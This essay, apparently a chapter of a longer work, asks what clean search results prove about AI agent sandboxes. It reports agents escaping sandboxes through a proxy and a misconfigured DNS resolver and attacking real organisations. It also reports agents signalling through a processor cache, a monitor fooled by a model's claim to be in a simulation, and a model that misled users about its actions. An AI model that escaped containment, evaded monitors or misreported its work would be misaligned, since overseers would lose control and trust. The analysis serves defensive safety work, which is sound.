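Researchers have argued since the early 2000s over whether finding and repairing flaws in software leaves fewer of them. If it does, a search that once found many flaws and now finds none would be good evidence of improvement.

Rescorla presented his case at a workshop in 2004, using ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities. He examined four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known vulnerabilities and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106. None showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery as it aged. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a convincing decline. He also pooled all 1,391 usable records and found that half of the remaining flaws disappeared about every two and a half years, although biases in the data exaggerated any decline. He concluded that the data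 were consistent with the stock of flaws not shrinking at all.

His doubts mattered because publishing a flaw has a cost. A patch tells attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against anyone who is slow to install the fix. Rescorla compared this with keeping quiet. If *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise rediscover the flaw, disclosure pays only when

*p* × (cost of secret attacks + cost of attacks after publication) > cost of attacks after publication.

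With *p* at 10%, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much harm as the attacks that follow publication. This is a serious objection to hunting for flaws in public software, but it barely applies to a company testing its own sandbox. An engineer who withdraws a shared credential or corrects a network rule doesn't publish anything, so the fix doesn't help attackers. The objection does apply if the flaw is in a product other companies also use, as it was with Artifactory.

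Ozment and Schechter reached a different conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and traced each vulnerability back to the version that introduced it. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

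The decline was slow, and people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws that they eventually reported. Based on a statistical model, they had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, which would leave about 40 in the code. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, using a smaller data set, had estimated that the depletion started earlier and went faster.

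Ozment and Schechter acknowledge limits to their study. Nobody recorded how many people were searching, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest. Six of the seven statistical models they tried did not fit the data well enough to use. They sometimes had to count a bundle of related fixes as one vulnerability, which could exaggerate how fast vulnerabilities were running out. They chose OpenBSD partly because, if flaws did not become scarcer there, they probably would not anywhere else. A decline in OpenBSD therefore doesn't establish one in software that gets less attention.

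More testing effort can also raise the number of flaws found. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, its developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. Few flaws were known before 2014 mostly because few people were looking.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities and also examined 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, which supports Ozment and Schechter's finding, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. Developers can therefore introduce new vulnerabilities as they add features, even while they fix old ones.

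The two sides reach different conclusions from similar numbers. At Rescorla's highest estimated rate of depletion, the supply of undiscovered flaws halves every two and a half years. Ozment and Schechter found that it took at least 2.6 years to find half the flaws. By either estimate, a large piece of software probably still has undiscovered flaws after a two-week search finds nothing new. An agent's sandbox may contain an operating system, a proxy and a browser, each with its own supply of flaws, and the sandbox's configuration may change every week.

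### Finding the same flaw twice

Rediscovery rates offer another way to judge how many flaws exist. Rescorla reasoned that the chance of somebody rediscovering a given flaw cannot exceed the share of all flaws that people find during the software's life. If flaws are plentiful, two searchers will seldom find the same one. This applies the logic of capture–recapture to whole communities of searchers instead of two teams.

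For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, had rare access to records of more than 200 zero-day exploits collected between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-day flaws within a year. Exploits remained usable for 6.9 years on average, though about a quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

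*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It first put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Soon after publication, *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) reported two mistakes in the paper. The revised version gives a rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Google's Android phone system.

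The studies counted different things, so both could be roughly right. Ablon and Bogart studied exploits that specialists had kept private, and the underlying flaws may have been harder to find than average. Their method also missed any rediscovery that the second finder kept secret, which would make 5.7% too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching for flaws at the same time. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, perhaps because bug hunters had converged on the same new feature or technique.

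Even the highest of these rates, 21.9% for Android, is discouraging for someone with a clean report from one team. It means that nearly four out of five of Android's known flaws had only one finder. The searchers were examining the same product, often at about the same time, and mostly found different flaws. A second team testing a sandbox might likewise find paths that the first team missed.

AI models could change these rates, since many people now search with the same few models. In 2026 an OpenAI tool called Codex Security independently flagged code patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program for running networks. Six flaws are far too few to estimate a rate, and finding a suspicious pattern doesn't show that an attack would work. But if searchers do start finding more of the same flaws, those flaws will stay secret for less time, and a defender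 who searches with the same model as an attacker will have a better idea of what that attacker can find.

### Old flaws in well-searched software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which the developers had since patched. The flaw must have been in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Skilled people had searched that code for decades, and their reports of flaws had become less frequent, but they had not found this one.

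The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.00006% on the failure rate after five million clean attempts. That limit could have been correct for the inputs those tools generated, but a searcher that can read the code and work out which input would break it does not have to find that input by chance.

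Rescorla had noticed something similar two decades earlier. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, had inherited flaws from the older program it was based on, and its own developers had missed them in audits. Human auditors have always missed flaws, but the tens of thousands of possible flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software suggest that in 2026 AI could recheck their work much more quickly than before.

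These discoveries make a falling report rate less reassuring. The decline in OpenBSD was real, but it measured how fast people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time. A better searcher can find more flaws. These may now run out faster than findable flaws did in the 2000s if maintainers can repair them as fast as models find them, which they could not do in 2026.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

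Anthropic faced the same problem when it looked for past incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had done, for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a sealed test. On 30 July it reported that it had found three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 evaluation runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

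The search had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, staff gathering material for METR noticed another group of runs with internet access. They scanned these and found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

No amount of care with the first 141,006 runs would have revealed the fourth incident, because it was outside the population those runs sampled. Statistical limits apply only to the population that was sampled.

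Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, partly because this search was broader and partly because it found all four known incidents. If it had missed one, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt the rest of its results. But four is a small sample, and a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time. At the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three, the search could therefore be missing up to about half of all incidents.

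Even that figure may be optimistic, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the wider search, and they were long and conspicuous. A brief intrusion that left few traces could be much harder to find. The first scan would also have passed over an agent that broke a rule without showing any sign of internet access, for example by leaving a message for another agent in a shared store. The roughly 472 million transcripts that the scan passed over were not checked again.

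The reviewer in the second stage was itself a Claude model, which could affect what it caught. Anthropic tested a separate monitor that also relied on a Claude model, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident. It had accepted the monitored model's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the commands and results, without the model's written reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

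Removing the reasoning would not always work. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm, and it flagged nothing in the commands and results. A reviewer would therefore need to read each transcript both with and without the reasoning. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer was not misled in that case, but Anthropic does not say whether it would have caught a less obvious incident.

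METR is independently investigating the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period when they happened. If it searches those transcripts using its own methods, its findings could serve as something like the second sample in capture–recapture. Finding an incident that Anthropic had missed would be the clearest sign that more remain.

Anthropic could also measure its search by planting invented incidents among the real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If the search found 45 out of 50, Anthropic could estimate that it catches about 90% of incidents like those. The invented incidents would have to be written by somebody who had not built the search, or they would contain the signs that the search already looks for.

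## When is there enough evidence to let an agent run?

An operator can never confirm by searching alone that no unintended paths remain, but must still decide at some point whether to let an agent run. The decision is easier if engineers can close paths without finding them first.

### Closing paths that nobody has found

The simplest way to close paths is to remove a connection. OpenAI took Artifactory out of its research containers after July, and an agent that cannot contact a proxy cannot use any of its flaws, including undiscovered zero-days. This closes only the paths that run through that connection. Somebody also has to confirm that the connection is gone, because a colleague can change a blocking rule by mistake. Unplugging a cable is harder to undo by accident, but most agents need some connection because the model usually runs on a different machine.

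For the connections that stay, engineers can use reachability analysis, in which a program works out, without sending any traffic, what the network rules and permission policies allow. The program turns each rule into a logical formula, such as "allow the message if it comes from an agent's container and is addressed to the proxy". It then searches for any message that the rules would let through from a container to an outside address, and either produces an example or proves that none exists. Amazon offers tools like this to its cloud customers.

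Such a proof covers far more cases than a tester could try. In IPv4, the sender, the destination, their port numbers and the type of traffic take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A tester trying a billion a second would need about 640 trillion years to get through them all. The program avoids this by handling whole ranges of addresses at once.

But the proof covers only the rules. If OpenAI had run such an analysis in June, it could have correctly confirmed that no rule let a container contact the internet directly. The analysis would have revealed the danger only if an engineer had told the program to assume that the proxy might forward anything it received. The program can make the same assumption about each service in turn, and rerun the analysis after each configuration change. It can't discover a zero-day or account for anything missing from its description of the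 network. For example, an analysis that left out name lookups would have missed the DNS resolver through which a model reached the internet in September.

Formal verification goes further by covering the code itself. Engineers write a precise description of what a program should do, called a specification, and prove mathematically that the code follows it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and a computer checked every step. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 prevents one program from reading or changing another's memory without permission.

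The 2009 seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler that translates C into machine instructions were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The isolation proofs don't cover timing, so two agents on a verified kernel might still signal through a processor's cache, as OpenAI's red-team agents did. A kernel also can't correct a bad decision about access. If the designers let an agent contact a package proxy, seL4 will allow it. Most containers share a Linux kernel, which an operator can't simply verify because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code.

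| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a connection | No path can use that connection | Other connections, and whether somebody restores this one |
| Reachability analysis | The rules, as described, permit no route of a given kind | Software flaws, and anything missing from the description |
| Formal verification | The code follows its specification for every input | Faulty hardware, a poor specification, timing and the access that designers grant |

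Testing is still useful after a proof, because testers can attack the proof's assumptions. In 2015, the American defence research agency DARPA let a red team attack an unmanned helicopter whose on-board computer ran seL4. The testers started with control of one compartment of the computer, as in an assumed breach, and did not reach the flight controls in six weeks. That result alone would be modest evidence, but the proof also gave a reason to expect the attack to fail, and the attack tested whether the engineers had configured the kernel properly.

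### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI has removed internet access on a large scale by training its most advanced models in what it calls an offline world, a searchable copy of web pages on its own machines. Engadget reports that agents still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved. According to OpenAI, a sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

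On 20 September, a model got out of OpenAI's offline copy of the web. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that it had already removed live access when the model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver. So even after a developer removes a connection, somebody has to test that it is gone. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, after its red-team agents had searched the environment.

According to the same statement, those agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity". This is narrower than claiming that no agent can reach the internet. The agents had found limited access through almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI has since made repairs, but its wording does not rule out a route that is hard to use, or one that is easy to use but sets off an alarm. In the second case, safety depends on how quickly something stops the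 agent.

OpenAI changed its plans for stopping agents between August and November 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the activity if they could not, so an agent could have kept running for about an hour after detection. By November, workloads were to stop automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, and OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

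The 35 seconds are counted from the instruction, so they don't include the time the monitor takes to detect a problem. A stop that fast would interrupt a break-in that takes hours, like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not prevent an agent from sending a stolen password, which takes a fraction of a second.

OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. It says it will restore access when its safeguards have improved enough, though Engadget notes that it hasn't said what would be enough. Many of its products do need the internet, because customers use them to browse and operate websites. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's behaviour and on product controls once a model leaves the research environment. A test that finds no problems offline is weak evidence about how a product will behave online.

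### Is sandboxing enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) evaluates other people's arguments on this question. He harshly criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding Artifactory in early July without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. He also suspects that the known incidents are only a small part of what happened, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. He notes that agents were still escaping in late September, after two months of repairs.

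These facts fit two explanations. OpenAI may have maintained its sandbox badly, in which case a better-run one might have held. The missing kernel patch and the DNS mistake, both avoidable, support this. Or capable agents may get through even a well-maintained sandbox. The zero-days in Artifactory support that, as do the three escapes in Dinaburg's experiment, two of which came after he had installed every available update. Better maintenance would have closed some paths but not others, so an operator running the strongest models needs protection that still works after the sandbox fails.

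OpenAI has accepted this. Its August post lists three safeguards meant to reinforce one another: monitoring, alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) and security measures that limit what the model can access. Engineers call this defence in depth.

The benefit of layering controls depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail once in 100 escape attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures have a cause that defeats both. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each control also fails separately with probability 0.009, so the chance of two separate failures is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about one in 925 attempts.

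| Share of failures with a common cause | Two controls fail together | Three controls fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

Over 1,000 attempts, the chance that two controls both fail on at least one attempt is about 10% if they fail independently and 66% if a tenth of their failures share a cause. If that shared cause would defeat every control, adding a third achieves almost nothing, and the operator would do better to look for the cause.

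A log server is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure, because an agent that took it over might be able to escape through it and delete the record of the escape. Another is a monitor that runs on the same kind of model as the agent, because both might misread the same evidence. Anthropic's monitor, for example, accepted Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation.

Nobody can measure the shared part well before an accident happens, so the 10% above is only an illustration. OpenAI's August design rule avoids the need for an estimate. The company designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not, by itself, give an agent unauthorised internet access. The July setup would have broken this rule, because an agent that controlled Artifactory was already online. Testers can check the rule by taking over each component in turn. OpenAI was still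 introducing these controls when the DNS mistake let a model out a month later. That mistake involved no compromise, so a good rule would also cover a single wrong setting.

### Evidence about the model

A developer has to test the model to estimate how often an agent would try to escape. OpenAI built a decoy test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra went for them in none. The safeguards monitored the runs but did not intervene. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

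The targets were decoys in a simulation, so both figures measure what the models would attempt, not whether the real proxy would have stopped them. A sound sandbox could contain GPT-5.6 Sol even if it attacked in 56% of runs, while Astra could run for months without using an open route that would remain available to the next model. The 56% is also not a rate for everyday use, as OpenAI cautions, because the tests used very hard tasks and told the model to develop exploits.

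We can estimate how often an agent will escape by multiplying how often it tries by how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose red-teaming suggests that one escape attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A model that tried in 56% of runs would escape about once in 1,800 runs, while one that tried in 1% of runs would escape about once in 100,000. This estimate only works if the success rate comes from attempts as determined as the agent's own. Someone who hijacks the agent can make it try in every run, which brings the rate back to one in 1,000, so the infrastructure has to be acceptable even if the agent always tries to escape.

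An agent that makes no attempts in 300 independent tests could still have a true rate of up to about 1%, which is the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three. OpenAI announced Astra's result without the number of tests, so this limit can't be calculated from the announcement. A model might also recognise a decoy and behave better than it otherwise would.

OpenAI's other test of this kind was closer to ordinary office work. Each run began just after auto-review, an automated check on the agent's actions, had refused one. The model could stop or look for a safer alternative, but it failed if it retried a similar command or used a poor configuration to get around the check. Astra never tried to get around the check.

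Good results for one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse on alignment tests. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had done, and sometimes used outside services when that might be unsafe.

### Putting the evidence into an argument

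A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever writes one divides the main claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence supports each. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and industries from aerospace to healthcare have used it since.

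For the company whose agents fix software bugs, the main claim might be that agents using the current model can be allowed to work without internet access for the next 90 days. Part of the case could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that somebody must defend |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cannot send a message outside | The company removed the connection. Reachability analysis found no route, even with each service in turn treated as hostile. A red-team model failed in 3,000 attempts | The red team was at least as capable as the agent |
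| If an agent gets out, it stops within a minute | Surprise drills | The monitor notices real escapes as readily as staged ones |
| An agent seldom tries to get out | Decoy tests, and tests with impossible tasks | The model did not recognise the tests |
| An agent cannot use the release key | An assumed-breach exercise from five starting states | Nobody has changed the login check since |

Early on, red-team results show the designers which dangers the case has to deal with. Later, testers try to disprove each claim. If they find a path, the company has to close it and test again, or make a weaker claim and decide whether that is still acceptable. Finding no path supports the first claim above, but the removed connection supports it more strongly because it explains why the attempts failed.

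OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in capability brings new complexity.

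The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For containment, developers should use saved versions of the model in training to repeatedly red-team the sandbox, the research infrastructure and the outer boundary, after checking that doing so is safe. They should also attack every service the model could access, including the copy of the web, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Because the tester is then about as capable as the agent, this helps with the assumption in the first row of the table. Developers should also keep transcripts where nobody can alter them and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. By October, OpenAI had made red-teaming with large amounts of computing power part of its own safety cases.

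Feakins and colleagues finished their paper before OpenAI published these guidelines, but several of their objections to earlier AI safety cases also apply here. They mainly object that developers call a system safe because they looked for problems at the end and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument for safety. A safety case that rested on 3,000 failed escape attempts would have the same weakness. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one framework for placing evidence directly under a claim with no reasoning to connect them.

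OpenAI's guidelines partly address the main complaint because they start during training, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a system's life into separate cases, since decisions made in one stage affect the others. For example, a proxy chosen for convenience in training could end up in a product.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues discuss this objection and share part of the worry, which safety engineers call "paper safety", meaning documents that merely approve a decision already made. They propose building the case from a continuing search for hazards.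 A company could also have a second team write the opposing argument, although some safety authorities have rejected formal "risk cases" of that kind.

Mowshowitz was unsure that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thought that implementing all of it would be a huge advance on current practice. It also matters a great deal who assesses the safety case. In Britain, an independent regulator assesses a nuclear operator's case. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can refuse permission, but all of them belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

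The evidence needed depends on what the agent could do if it escaped. Little is needed if it could at worst damage a disposable container, but if it could use a release key, the operator needs strong evidence that every control in its way works. An operator without enough evidence can let the agent do less, as OpenAI did after July. It first restored a limited way to run code and then examined its workloads one by one. In mid-August, a significant number of the workloads involving Astra were still waiting for stronger isolation.

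### Restarting tests in Britain, and advice from Australia

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same decision after its agents attacked real people and organisations in July. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes before restarting them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has made all three and can resume most of its evaluations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

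AISI tightened its control of internet access, the permission its agents had misused. It also began monitoring evaluations as they run. In July, agents had been active for three days before staff noticed data leaving, and a person watching live might have stopped them on the first day. Finally, AISI reconsidered the design of the evaluations and their environments, which matters because a badly configured prompt had misled some of the agents in July.

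Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said after the incidents that detecting them afterwards "will not be enough". Before resuming external cyber evaluations in August, Anthropic deployed a classifier that checks for a model probing its environment aggressively, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting online. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Of these responses, only blocking could stop a single harmful message, but a classifier can miss things and will sometimes interrupt a cyber evaluation that is going as intended.

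Australia's guidance of November 2026 is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre applies it to agents that can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and to models with reduced safeguards. The agency asks for work on the sandbox, incident plans and human oversight. It also gives advice on permissions, credentials and emergency shutdowns, and tells organisations to fix the vulnerabilities they find and use the lessons of past incidents in later tests. The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use, for which the agency has separate guidance.

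### When to test again

A safety case holds only for the system it describes, so the operator should decide in advance which changes reopen it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, a retrained version of the old one or a much larger token budget | The full search for paths and the tests of the model's behaviour |
| A new tool, credential, network rule or shared service | Reachability analysis, scripted checks and an assumed breach of the new part |
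| An upgrade to a component, or news of a flaw in it | An attack on that component, after installing any patch |
| A repair | The old route, and a search for new ones |
| A different monitor or on-call procedure | A surprise drill |
| A new kind of task, especially one the agent may be unable to finish | Runs in which the agent gets stuck |
| An incident elsewhere involving the same software or test supplier | A check of whether earlier runs used the same faulty part |

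The operator can automate some of this by running reachability analysis after every change to the rules and blocking a job from starting if a forbidden route appears. A full search takes too many resources to repeat after every settings change, so small changes could add up unnoticed. This is a reason to give every safety case an expiry date, such as the 90 days in the example.

The last row of the table depends on good records. After the summer's misconfigured tests, Irregular said that its customers' public disclosures all came from the same underlying problem in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. One supplier's mistake can therefore undermine several developers' evidence. The commentary recommends that for every run the evaluator record the test environment's version, the network rules, the permitted targets and the configuration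 of the model and its safeguards.

With those records, an evaluator who discovers a fault in March can work out which tests in January it affected. SC Media also recommends contracts that require the evaluator to tell every affected customer, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. Otherwise a developer could keep relying on a clean result from a sandbox that the evaluator knows was open.
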